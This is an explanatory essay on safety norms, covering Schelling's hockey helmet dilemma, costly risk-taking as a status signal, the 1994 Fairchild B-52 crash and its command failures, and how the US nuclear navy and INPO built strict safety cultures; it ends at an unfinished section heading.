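In 1969 Ted Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a hockey stick. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, an article by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) on choices that affect other people, opens with Newsweek's account of why players still went without helmets. Chicago's star Bobby Hull blamed "vanity". Other players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, or feared that opponents would ridicule them. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he went without one "because the other guys don't". He thought nobody would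 mind if the league made everyone wear one. Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but according to Schelling he didn't.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen among people who all understand the danger. Let a player's "bareness" be 1 without a helmet and 0 with one, and suppose that

payoff = 5 × (own bareness − share of players bare) − 3 × own bareness.

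The first part is the advantage a player gains over rivals by seeing better or looking tougher, and the second is the risk of injury.

| Share of players bare | Payoff to a bare player | Payoff to a player in a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | 0 |
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 60% | −1 | −3 |
| All | −3 | −5 |

In a large group, one player's choice barely changes the share, so going bare is always worth 2 more than wearing a helmet. (Counting the player's own head in the share cuts the gain to 2 − 5/*n* in a group of *n*, which is still positive for three or more players.) Everyone therefore goes bare and ends up with −3, when they could all have had 0 by wearing helmets. The edge is relative to other players, so it cancels out when everyone goes bare, but the risk of injury remains.

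Schelling calls this a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. His article pays particular attention to *k*, the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves together while everyone else continues as before. In the example, *k* is about 40% of the players. If exactly 40% wear helmets, they get −3, the same as when nobody wore one, and if more do, they do better than that. A pact could therefore benefit its members without including the whole league. But the players outside it would do better still, and any member could gain 2 by quitting, so the pact would need enforcement.

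The player who went without a helmet "because the other guys don't" doesn't quite fit the example, in which a player's best choice doesn't depend on what others do. He sounds more like a conformist, who would wear a helmet if enough others did. Schelling also analyzes groups of conformists. They can settle with nearly everybody wearing helmets or almost nobody, and once nearly everybody wears one, nobody has a reason to stop. So if the league imposed a helmet rule and later dropped it, conformists would keep their helmets on, while players in a true dilemma would take them off again.

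### From Masterton to MacTavish

The National Hockey League (NHL) eventually did both of these things, though not very cleanly.

On 13 January 1968 Bill Masterton, a 29-year-old rookie with the Minnesota North Stars, was hit and struck his bare head on the ice. He died about 30 hours later, as Newsday recounts. Some relatives and teammates believed an earlier head injury had contributed, but the autopsy attributed his death to the hit and the fall, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Masterton's death a haunting memory* (2015). The league didn't require helmets for another 11 years.

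Players began wearing helmets anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer dates an increase from 1972, when a Soviet team wearing helmets impressed the NHL's stars in an eight-game series. The Soviets' performance counted against the beliefs that helmets slowed players down and that only timid players wore them. By the 1978–79 season, about 70% of NHL players wore helmets.

The invented numbers can't produce that result, because they make playing without a helmet the better choice for everyone. Two changes to the example could plausibly explain it without a rule requiring helmets. First, players may have differed. Someone who put the risk of injury at 6 instead of 3 would lose 1 by playing without a helmet, and so would wear one whatever others did. Second, the prestige of playing without one may have shrunk as helmets became common and good players wore them.

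In August 1979, the NHL made helmets mandatory for everyone who entered the league after 1 June of that year. Players who had signed their first professional contract earlier could still play without one if they signed a waiver. According to Puck Junk's *Helmet Holdouts* (2019), no more than ten players were still doing so ten years later. According to theScore's *This Day in Hockey History*, Craig MacTavish, whom Boston had drafted in 1978, was the only one left in his last two seasons before he retired in 1997.

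For the 1992–93 and 1993–94 seasons, the NHL made helmets optional for all players, hoping that its stars would take them off and become easier to recognize on television. In *Greg Smyth Was One of Hockey's Last Helmetless Players*, Barry (2018) found only one player who did so in the regular season. Greg Smyth, a Calgary defenseman who had grown up watching bareheaded players in Toronto, recalled playing about ten games without a helmet before putting it back on. Brett Hull, Bobby's son, played without one in the 1993 All-Star Game and then went back to wearing it.

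If players still benefited from going without a helmet, far more of them should have done so when they had the chance. The result fits conformity much better, at least by 1992. It also fits habit, since every player who entered the league after the 1979 cutoff had worn a helmet for his whole NHL career. This episode isn't enough to distinguish conformity from habit, but it suggests that the league no longer needed the rule to keep most players in helmets.

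A binding rule may have helped bring that about by changing what a helmet meant. Schelling observed that choosing to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. He thought motorcyclists probably wore helmets more gladly in states that required them. Under such a rule, people who wanted protection all along can have it without revealing anything about their nerve. The 1979 rule required helmets for newcomers but left veterans a choice, so a veteran's playing without one could still be taken as a sign of nerve.

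### Danger as proof of skill

Going without protection can also be a costly signal, an act that shows a quality such as skill because the act is harder or more dangerous for people who lack that quality. Suppose an ironwork crew admires anyone who crosses a beam untied. The prestige is worth 5 points to a worker, and a fall takes away 100. A skilled worker falls on 1% of crossings and an unskilled worker on 10%, both far higher rates than any real trade would tolerate.

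- Skilled: 5 − (0.01 × 100) = +4
- Unskilled: 5 − (0.10 × 100) = −5

Only skilled workers gain from crossing, so the crew is right to treat it as evidence of skill. This holds as long as the prestige is worth more than 1 and less than 10. Below that range nobody crosses, and above it everybody does, so crossing no longer shows who is skilled.

A public warning can raise the value of such a display. Suppose at first nobody knows the crossing is dangerous. Good and bad workers all cross because it's quick, so crossing earns no respect. Then the company announces the true odds. The unskilled stop, but the skilled still find it worth the risk. Those who cross now stand out, and the prestige of crossing rises from 0 to 5. The warning has put fewer people at risk, but it has also made the shortcut a status marker. If the warning made crossing so glamorous that the prestige passed 10, the unskilled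 would start crossing again.

Hong Kong's bamboo scaffolders may be in a position like this. According to The Society Pages, officials increasingly treat bamboo as dangerous, which adds to the stigma on the trade, and a "macho" culture has long helped the workers stay respectable. This shows that official warnings and macho displays can exist side by side, but not that the warnings made the displays more valuable.

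Another problem is that unskilled workers may imitate skilled ones. An unskilled worker in the example has a 10% chance of falling on each crossing, and so about a 35% chance of making ten crossings in a row without a fall. A worker with that record could easily decide that the 10% figure applies to other people. Once workers estimate their own risk at below 5%, the display seems worth it to them.

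The rest of the crew would struggle to correct the mistake. A skilled worker has a 99% chance of crossing safely and an unskilled one has a 90% chance, so watching someone succeed once shows almost nothing about their skill. The crew had been judging skill by who was willing to try, which stops working when overconfident workers try too. Skilled workers who want to stand out may then look for something more dangerous. Real accidents are much rarer than in this example, so false confidence has longer to grow.

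The theory suits Haas's ironworkers fairly well, because composure on a beam is hard to fake and partners need to know who has it. It may also apply to Slotin's hand-held demonstration at Los Alamos and to oil workers' displays of toughness. It suits hockey less well. Smyth thought that opponents may have kept their sticks down when he played bareheaded. If they did, he was partly testing their restraint. Playing bareheaded probably signaled courage more than skill. Barry, writing 25 years later, still credits Smyth with having "the guts" to do it.

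### Telling the explanations apart

Prestige is an attractive explanation for going without protection partly because it makes a more interesting story than discomfort does. The competing explanations imply different remedies, so one way to tell which is right is to try the remedies and see which work.

| Why people go without protection | What should change their behavior |
|---|---|
| They compete for status | A rule that binds everyone, or having no audience |
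| They enjoy the control | Some other outlet for skill; an audience should matter little |
| The gear is uncomfortable | Better gear, even without a rule |
| They are used to going without | Starting newcomers with the gear |
| They are in a hurry, or pay depends on output | More time, or pay that doesn't reward speed |
| They misjudge what their peers think | Publishing an anonymous poll |

There is some evidence that discomfort put players off helmets. Vintage Detroit's *A short, heads-up history of the Hockey helmet* says that early helmets fitted badly and that players who wore them were mocked, so both comfort and status discouraged wearing one. MacTavish said going without was "just a comfort thing", according to The Pink Puck's *This Day in Hockey History* (2019). The last person to go without a helmet on NHL ice was an official, Mick McGeough, who did so until nearly a decade after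 MacTavish retired, according to The Hockey News' *The last NHL officials to work without helmets*. Referees have no opponents to intimidate, so comfort or habit seems a likelier reason in his case.

Habit also explains why MacTavish tried a helmet in 1988–89 but went back to playing without one the next season. A competitive edge can't explain it, because he had his best scoring year with the helmet on. Grunge's *Why Was Craig MacTavish One Of The Last Helmetless Players* quotes him as saying he took it off "for whatever reason".

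Haste and pay are a more plausible explanation in construction than in hockey. The ironworkers' main complaint was that tying off slowed them down, and Ironworkers Local 512 credits retractable lanyards and sliding beam clamps with making tying off less of a burden. But employers were also firing people who refused to tie off, so it's hard to know whether the equipment or the enforcement mattered more. Comparing sites that got the better equipment first with sites that got strict enforcement first would help.

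Paap (2003), in *Voluntarily Put Themselves in Harm's Way*, goes further and argues that so-called worker culture in construction is a response to the industry's unwritten rules. In this view, people mistake a forced response for a free choice and take it as proof that the workers consented. This is a fair warning about every status explanation in this kind of work, since a worker whose employer supplies no harness isn't sending a signal by going without one. But Paap's argument doesn't rule out prestige, because a crew under pressure may well come to admire whoever copes with it best. Observing the same crew with and without a deadline, and with and without onlookers, would show how much pressure and prestige each contribute.

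Misjudged peer opinion is the rival explanation that is hardest to distinguish from the helmet dilemma. If everyone hides their fear, as Haas's ironworkers did, each may think the others are unafraid and would lose respect for anyone who wore a harness. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Schelling mostly assumes that people see one another's choices without serious misperception, and warns that this is a special and often easy case. Even people who see others' choices accurately may not know what those others would prefer.

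Later writers include a secret ballot in the hockey story, but it is weak evidence of what players wanted. A 2005 Taipei Times column says that players almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret, and Ariely's *N.H.L and fuel-economy* gives a similar version. Schelling's 1973 article opens with the Newsweek quotations instead, and Gray's *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule* describes resistance when the league adopted helmets.

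Even a genuine vote wouldn't show why players went without helmets, but what they did after the result was published could. If they had simply misread one another, many should start wearing helmets the next day. If they were caught in Schelling's dilemma, they would keep playing without helmets until they got a rule, even after learning that everyone wanted one. The player in Newsweek already believed that most of the others felt the same way, and he still didn't wear a helmet.

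## The B-52 crash at Fairchild Air Force Base, 1994

On 24 June 1994, a B-52 bomber crashed at Fairchild Air Force Base, near Spokane, Washington, while its crew practiced for an air show. All four officers aboard died. The pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Arthur "Bud" Holland, was chief of standardization and evaluation for the 92nd Bomb Wing, so he was responsible for ensuring that its other pilots knew and followed the rules. Air Force investigators blamed Holland, but also base commanders for letting him keep flying during three years of recklessness, according to The Seattle Times' *Fairchild B-52 Crash Report Said To Fault Command, Pilot* (1994).

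The fullest account is *Darker Shades of Blue* (Kern, 1995), by an Air Force officer and pilot. It draws on 49 testimonies to the accident board and 11 interviews that Kern conducted himself. Kern set out to study failed leadership, and his witnesses already knew about the crash when they spoke. But some of the evidence dates from before the crash, including videotapes of Holland's flying and several officers' refusals to fly with him.

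### The last turn

In a level turn the wings tilt, so part of their lift pulls the aircraft sideways, and they must produce more total lift to hold it up. The lift required equals the aircraft's weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle, and the speed at which the wings stall rises with the square root of that lift.

| Bank angle | Lift needed, compared with level flight | Rise in stalling speed |
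|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.15 times | 7% |
| 45° | 1.41 times | 19% |
| 60° | 2 times | 41% |

*Accountability* (Battema, 2012), an Air War College paper on how the Air Force disciplines commanders, reports that the B-52's technical manual set limits of 30 degrees of bank and 15 degrees of pitch. Holland planned turns at 65 degrees of bank for the show. The wing commander, Colonel William Brooks, told him to stay within 45 degrees of bank and 25 of pitch, still well over the manual's limits.

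At the end of the practice, another aircraft was on the runway, so Holland asked to circle the control tower. He flew a tight turn at about 250 feet. As the bank passed 60 degrees, the bomber was flying at 145 knots but needed about 147 to avoid a stall. It rolled past 90 degrees, clipped a power line and hit the ground 18 minutes after takeoff. The accident board's list of the rules Holland broke during the flight fills three pages (Swopes, 2018, *24 June 1994, 14:16 PDT (21:16 UTC)*).

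### Seven earlier flights

Kern documents seven earlier occasions on which Holland broke the rules. The "operations commander" in the table is the colonel in charge of the wing's flying, whose official title changed during the period.

| Flight | What Holland did | Who saw it or complained | What commanders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 1991, air show | Exceeded bank and pitch limits and flew over the crowd | The wing commander (Weinman) and the operations commander (Julich) watched | Nothing on record |
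| 12 July 1991, squadron ceremony | Made passes at perhaps 100 to 200 feet, with steep turns | Senior staff watched; Julich's deputy, Capotosti, complained to him | Perhaps a spoken reprimand |
| 17 May 1992, air show | Made steep, low turns and climbed with the nose more than 60° up | Senior staff watched; Capotosti was upset | Capotosti, once promoted, threatened to ground him |
| 14–15 April 1993, mission near Guam | Flew too close to another B-52 and let a crewman film from the bomb bay | Both crews took part; a navigator, Donnelly, later showed a superior the video | Nothing |
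| 8 August 1993, air show | Flew steep turns and a climb that one witness put at 80° | The wing commander (Richards) watched | Nothing |
| 10 March 1994, Yakima bombing range | Crossed a ridge at under 30 feet, where the minimum was 500 | His crew complained; their squadron commander, McGeehan, asked for his grounding | A spoken reprimand from the operations commander (Pellerin) |
| 17 June 1994, air-show practice | Exceeded the limits Brooks had just set | Pellerin was aboard; Brooks saw part of it from the ground | Nothing |

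Holland broke many of these rules in front of a crowd, with his commanders watching.

### Why nobody acted on the whole pattern

Between 1991 and 1994 the wing had four commanders and three operations commanders, and the bomb squadron had five commanders. Capotosti told Holland in 1992 that one more violation would ground him permanently, but didn't write the warning down. By the next summer Pellerin had replaced him, and the threat was no longer in force. Kern argues that Holland could treat every new commander as a fresh start.

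Turnover explains only part of this, because some people stayed or came back in other jobs. Capotosti knew in 1992 that this was not a first offense, because he had urged Julich to act in 1991. Steve Harper, who commanded the squadron until the 1991 ceremony, was deputy operations commander by 1993, when he advised Donnelly not to show parts of the Guam video. Pellerin was already in charge of operations at the 1993 air show, so he didn't have to learn about it from a predecessor.

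Holland's reputation probably did more to protect him. He had more than 5,000 hours in B-52s and had passed all 31 of his check flights. One wing commander said he was probably the best B-52 pilot in the wing. But a former instructor said that Holland broke regulations or exceeded limits "virtually every time he flew". Kern thinks such pilots learn which rules they can break and in front of whom, but that can't explain the air shows, where Holland's superiors saw the same steep turns as everyone else and apparently took them as proof of his skill.

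Holland's job made this worse. Before the 1993 show, the wing commander, Brigadier General James Richards, relied on Pellerin to make sure the routine was legal, and Pellerin relied on Holland, his chief of evaluation.

In June 1994 a flight surgeon told the wing's chief of safety that he was worried about the upcoming air show. The chief replied that Holland was a good pilot and "the maneuvers had been done before". The earlier flights had also broken the rules, so this reply is an example of normalization of deviance. Holland was excused from rules on the ground too, and regularly parked in a no-parking zone beside the wing headquarters. When a captain asked how he got away with it, a lieutenant colonel answered, "I don't know--he just does."

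### McGeehan's attempt to ground Holland

Captain Eric Jones, an instructor pilot, was in the copilot's seat on the Yakima flight. He told Holland that Holland was breaking the rules. When that failed, Jones pretended to be ill, and Holland climbed briefly. Later, as a ridge approached, Jones shouted at Holland to climb, got no response, and pulled back on the controls himself. Jones thought they cleared the ridge by about 15 feet, and another crew member thought it was about three. The two navigators were yelling at Holland, who laughed. Holland had also called one of them "a pussy" for refusing to open the bomb doors for a photograph while live weapons were aboard.

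The next day Jones told the squadron's operations officer, Major Don Thompson, that he would quit flying for the Air Force rather than fly with Holland again. Thompson said several other pilots had told him the same. Thompson was Holland's friend and felt he was betraying him, but after seeing a video of the flight he went straight to the squadron commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mark McGeehan.

McGeehan agreed that Holland, the wing's chief of evaluation, should stop flying, but only Pellerin could ground him. Pellerin heard from McGeehan and then from Holland, who said he had been showing junior crew what the aircraft could do. Pellerin reprimanded Holland, accepted his promise to follow the rules, and let him keep flying. He didn't watch the video, ask earlier commanders about Holland, or tell Brooks.

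McGeehan then decided to let his crews fly with Holland only when he was aboard himself. Holland boasted to Jones that McGeehan had tried and failed to ground him, and said he didn't respect McGeehan as a man, a commander or a pilot. On the day of the crash McGeehan was the copilot. The squadron's senior navigator, Lieutenant Colonel Ken Huston, was aboard because a more junior navigator had refused to fly the show with Holland. The fourth man was Colonel Robert Wolff, the vice wing commander, whom Brooks had added that morning as a safety observer. It was to be Wolff's last flight before he retired, and his wife and friends planned to meet him with champagne.

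Battema presents McGeehan as a model of accountability. McGeehan was brave, and by flying with Holland himself he kept junior officers out of danger. But this also gave Holland the crew he needed to keep flying. If the whole squadron had openly refused to fly with Holland, Pellerin might have had to explain to Brooks why his air-show pilot had no crew.

### What junior pilots learned

Some pilots copied Holland. Captain Nolan Elliott, who had watched several of his shows, tried the steep climb at an air show in Kamloops, Canada. His navigator said the bomber slowed to 70 knots, about 80 knots below the minimum for such maneuvers. Kern attributes its recovery to luck. At Roswell, New Mexico, a newly qualified aircraft commander copied a low turn, banked at more than 60 degrees. Even if Holland's risky flying was reliable evidence of his skill, less skilled pilots could not tell from it whether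 they would survive the same maneuvers.

Commanders had foreseen this. Capotosti had worried in 1991 about how Holland's flying looked to young crews. Pellerin said he had told Holland that younger crews might kill themselves attempting the same maneuvers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Officer Pleads Guilty In Fairchild B-52 Crash* (1995). At least one senior officer encouraged imitation. Battema recounts a low-level flight by two B-52s in which Holland flew so low that he raised a trail of dust, and the then vice wing commander, aboard the other aircraft, urged his own junior pilot to do the same.

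Others learned that complaining was useless. One pilot asked why he should have said anything when the whole wing staff had watched Holland in 1991 and "given him a license to steal". Donnelly said his squadron commander had used the Guam video to pressure him into a scheduling job, but the commander denied it. Donnelly went to the base's legal office and was told he couldn't win.

The squadron split over Holland, whose admirers one pilot called "his groupies." The Spokesman-Review editorial *Air Force Hush Job Skips Accountability* describes personnel gathering to film his stunts. Officers who refused to fly with him also found support in the squadron. Ironworkers had to win the respect of the partners who depended on them. At Fairchild, however, much of the admiration that protected Holland came from senior officers, while the people who regularly had to sit beside him included his harshest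 critics.

### Who was punished

Only Pellerin faced a court-martial. The Air Force charged him with three counts of dereliction of duty, and in May 1995 he pleaded guilty to two. He admitted that he hadn't sought the approval required for the air-show routine, though he said he hadn't known it was required. He also admitted that he should have looked further into complaints about Holland. In return, the Air Force dropped the charge of failing to ground Holland, though that was his most consequential decision. Pellerin could have gone to prison for six months and lost his pension. Instead, the judge gave him a written reprimand and docked his pay by $7,500, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Air Force Reprimands, Fines Colonel* (1995).

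Brooks had approved the routine although regulations gave him no authority to do so, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Air Force Reschedules Court-Martial For Today*. He testified in Pellerin's case under a grant of immunity. Battema found that Brooks received a letter of reprimand and lost his promotion to general and his next command, but retired with full benefits. None of the commanders who had watched the earlier shows faced a court-martial over them.

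### One rogue pilot or a failed chain of command?

Good evidence supports calling Holland a rogue. He exceeded Brooks's limits two days after hearing them. Weeks before the crash, he said that a senior officer aboard might be "the boss on the ground, but I'm the boss in the air". Most pilots in the wing did not fly like this, and several risked their careers to object.

The prosecutor made a similar argument, telling the court that the failure was Pellerin's and not the Air Force's. John Nance, an aviation safety consultant and reserve officer, replied that the Air Force blames an individual "to avoid blaming the system".

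The wing's earlier history supports Nance. In March 1987 one of its tanker aircraft crashed at Fairchild while practicing with a B-52 for an air show, killing seven people. GAO's *Strategic Air Command* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the wing had flown its routine before headquarters approved it. The routine called for the tanker to bank 45 degrees, beyond the normal limit of 30, and nobody had issued the necessary waiver. The command had no air-show regulations, and the auditors recommended writing some. By the 1990s Fairchild's shows needed approval from higher headquarters, but the wing flew them in 1992 and 1993 without it. The officer who commanded the wing in 1992 said he had assumed somebody had obtained it.

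But commanders did enforce limits on other pilots. The site commander at Roswell grounded the pilot who copied Holland's turn. Weinman, who took no recorded action over Holland's 1991 show, had threatened the year before to ground any pilot who flew too low in an exercise on Guam. The failure at Fairchild therefore looks more like an exemption for one man than a complete breakdown of command. The judge in Pellerin's case told him, "You treated him as a special case." Holland was responsible for how he flew, but his commanders could have ended the exemption at any time from 1991 on.

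### Giving junior crew a voice

By 1994 civil aviation had spent almost two decades trying to make it easier for junior crew members to speak up. On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM aircraft, one of the airline's most senior instructors, had started his takeoff without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway, the captain said it was, and nobody questioned him further.

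Two years later NASA held a workshop on such failures, and in 1981 United Airlines began one of the first full programs of what became known as crew resource management. The training teaches captains to invite objections, and junior crew members to state a concern plainly, repeat it if the captain ignores it, and propose a specific action. Crews practice this in simulators and then discuss how they behaved.

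The training seems to change behavior at least somewhat. A 2008 meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found large effects on attitudes and behavior, but it pooled only 16 studies. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations in 2006, found more mixed results for behavior, and could not tell whether the training had made flying safer. Airline accident rates fell over these decades, but airlines were also getting better engines, simulators and collision warnings, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the training.

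Confidential reporting began slightly earlier. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and 92 people died. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting program, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names before sharing a report, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days.

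Pilots and others have since filed well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes if it's safe to do so. The reports have also led to many warnings about specific hazards. They can't show whether the system made accidents rarer, since nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

Neither reform deals directly with what went wrong at Fairchild. Jones did almost exactly what crew training recommends when he objected, repeated himself, took the controls and reported the flight the next day. ESMT Berlin's *The limits of leading others* (2014) uses the crash to argue that codes of behavior work only if the organization supports them. A confidential report with the names removed could have warned the Air Force that someone was flying bombers too low, but it couldn't have identified Holland as the pilot to ground.

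## How the US nuclear navy and power industry built strict norms

Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the US Navy's reactor program from the late 1940s until 1982, made it hard for someone as reckless as the pilot Bud Holland to serve in it. He chose the officers himself, trained them for a year before they joined a nuclear ship, and made captains write to him about their problems. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up an inspection body that borrowed some of the navy's methods. Both systems have good safety records but have also had embarrassing failures.

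### What Rickover did

Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, described to Congress a program of 153 reactors that had gone 26 years without a reactor accident. He was irritated that people kept asking for the trick behind this record. One admiral, whose conventional ships kept having engine trouble, had asked him for a copy of a single procedure, but the procedure didn't help. Rickover thought the parts of his program worked only together.

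Rickover started with selection. Several of his senior staff interviewed each officer candidate, and then he did. Other admirals wanted him to set academic requirements and take anyone who met them, but he thought some people with fine grades could never be put in charge of a reactor. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster* warns that the many stories about these interviews have often distorted their purpose. The program looked at conduct as well as ability. Frequent traffic violations could keep a person out, whereas Holland's illegal parking at Fairchild had only puzzled people.

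Students spent six months on theory and about six more at a working reactor on land, where they traced the pipes by hand and learned about 60 separate systems. Instructors asked them what each step was for and what would happen if they skipped it. To qualify, an officer had to run the plant while three people graded him separately, and all three had to pass him. Drills continued after the students went to sea.

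Captains reported plant problems through a formal system and also wrote to Rickover personally, so bad news could reach him without passing through officers who might have softened it.

Rickover also insisted that one named person answer for the whole program, because he thought shared responsibility meant nobody was responsible. He held posts in both the navy and the civilian atomic agency so that neither could blame the other. About a quarter of his headquarters engineers had been there for more than 20 years. At Fairchild, by contrast, warnings had tended to be lost when a commander left.

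The danger is that nobody can stop the person in charge. In 1981 the submarine La Jolla briefly went out of control during a sea trial that Rickover, then 81, was directing. The navy secretary, who already wanted him gone, forced him to retire soon afterwards, and the government set an eight-year term for the job.

Rickover gave much of the credit to engineering. He designed for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones, and wanted reactors that could handle expected changes before an operator did anything. When people pressed him to make submarines lighter by cutting the radiation shielding, he refused because he had calculated that removing 100 tons would save only 2% of a typical submarine's weight and raise the crew's exposure tenfold.

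His record was also weaker evidence than it sounds. By 1979 the navy had accumulated about 1,800 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If accidents happen independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. An outsider could therefore have been 95% confident only that the rate was below 3/1,800, or one accident per 600 reactor-years. At that limit, 153 reactors would have an accident about every four years. The navy has since passed 7,000 reactor-years without a known reactor accident, which lowers the limit to about one per 2,300 reactor-years.

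### Thresher and SUBSAFE

Rickover's count left out the navy's worst submarine disaster, because it didn't begin with the reactor. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice seems to have blocked the pipes.

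During Thresher's last maintenance period, the shipyard had a warning about the ship's brazed joints. Inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of the roughly 3,000 joints of the suspect kind, on the condition that testing not delay the ship. They found 14% of the tested joints substandard. At that rate, the whole vessel would have had more than 400 bad joints. The condition was an ordinary form of production pressure, in this case written into the terms of the inspection.

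The navy created its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, less than two months after Thresher sank. The program certifies only that a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface if water gets in, deliberately leaving fire, weapons and reactor safety to other programs. Certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing. Workers sign a record of each job, and without that record there is no certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A welder's reputation therefore can't replace evidence the way Holland's did.

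One of the two main kinds of audit checks a sample of the records and installed equipment on a particular submarine before it goes to sea. The other examines the organizations that do the work, including contractors, shipyards and the program's own headquarters. Finally, the three offices responsible for technical standards, for cost and schedule, and for SUBSAFE meet to certify the submarine. Any of them can halt the process until its concern is resolved, so people who don't have to answer for the delivery date can stop the work. At yearly training, staff also listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

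| Period | Submarines lost outside combat |
|---|---|
| 1915–1963 | 16, about one every three years |
| Since SUBSAFE began | 1 (USS Scorpion in 1968, with 99 aboard), which the program had not certified |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of SUBSAFE, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats or hazards outside its scope. In the 1920s, for example, surface ships rammed and sank the S-51 and the S-4, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593)*. Between the end of the Second World War and the loss of Thresher, the navy lost only two other submarines at sea, one after a battery fire and one in a collision. Three losses in 18 years is a fairer baseline than 16 in 48. Even at that lower rate, the navy would have lost about ten more by now instead of one. The program exists for emergencies like the one in 2005, when the USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain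 at high speed and still surfaced, although one sailor died.

SUBSAFE's discipline had decayed by the mid-1980s, when audits and a senior review group found complacency "fostered by past success" and people treating standards as goals instead of requirements. But the navy found these problems by looking for them, before another submarine sank. That is better evidence for the program than a long run without losses, which could also make people careless.

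### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

Civilian reactor operators had nothing like this when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

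Eighteen months earlier, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had made much the same mistake. Their reactor was at low power and they found the open valve in time, so the fuel did not melt. Engineers at the manufacturer saw how dangerous the misunderstanding could be and asked the company to send operators new instructions, but it sent none before the accident in Pennsylvania.

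President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It concluded in October 1979 that the basic problems lay with people and organizations more than with equipment. Training was poor, warnings did not circulate, and both the industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had come to believe that plants were already safe enough. The commission thought following regulations had become a substitute for thinking about safety. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted by the advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

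The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its first president, Dennis Wilkinson, had been the first captain of USS Nautilus, the navy's first nuclear submarine. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's main study of INPO, describes former navy officers trying to change managers who had treated a reactor as just another way to boil water.

### Inspections, grades and embarrassed executives

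Rees's title refers to the utilities' fear that one more accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. This fear gave each company a reason to care how the others ran their plants. The companies also had a financial reason, since federal law makes reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant. Devanney, an opinion blogger, calls that arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation.

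INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Plants receive a major visit about every two years. For the largest reviews, a team of 18 to 25 people, some on loan from other utilities, observes work at the plant and how control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. The team compares what it sees with standards that often exceed legal requirements, grades the plant from 1 to 5, and briefs the utility's chief executive in person. INPO runs many of these reviews jointly with the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after Chernobyl.

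The grades are private, but other chief executives learn them. Rees describes meetings at which INPO's president showed executives how the plants ranked, so those at the bottom had to face their peers. This made a well-run reactor a source of prestige among people who control budgets. Attendance at a meeting about the evaluations is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one utility told the magazine that he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear units but was less sure about his coal plants.

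Shame didn't always persuade companies to improve. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which it gained more authority. INPO can take a complaint to a company's board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. In the best-known case, the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO told the owner's board that management was the problem, and the company's top executives left the following year.

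INPO also sends its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, and the results affect members' premiums. It withholds them from the public on the grounds that staff speak frankly only if outsiders can't use their words against the plant. Confidential reporting in aviation relies on much the same reasoning, but INPO keeps the plant's overall grade secret as well as the names of the people who talked. Nuclear Watch New Mexico cites a 1991 congressional audit as evidence that reliance on INPO's reports had reduced what the public could see.

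In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns, or "scrams", per year of operation, and by the mid-1990s about one or fewer. Average output rose from under 60% of capacity to around 90% over two decades. INPO says the median plant could deliver more than 93% of its maximum output at the end of 2024, but it also says scrams had risen over the previous winter. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

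### Can an organization keep this up?

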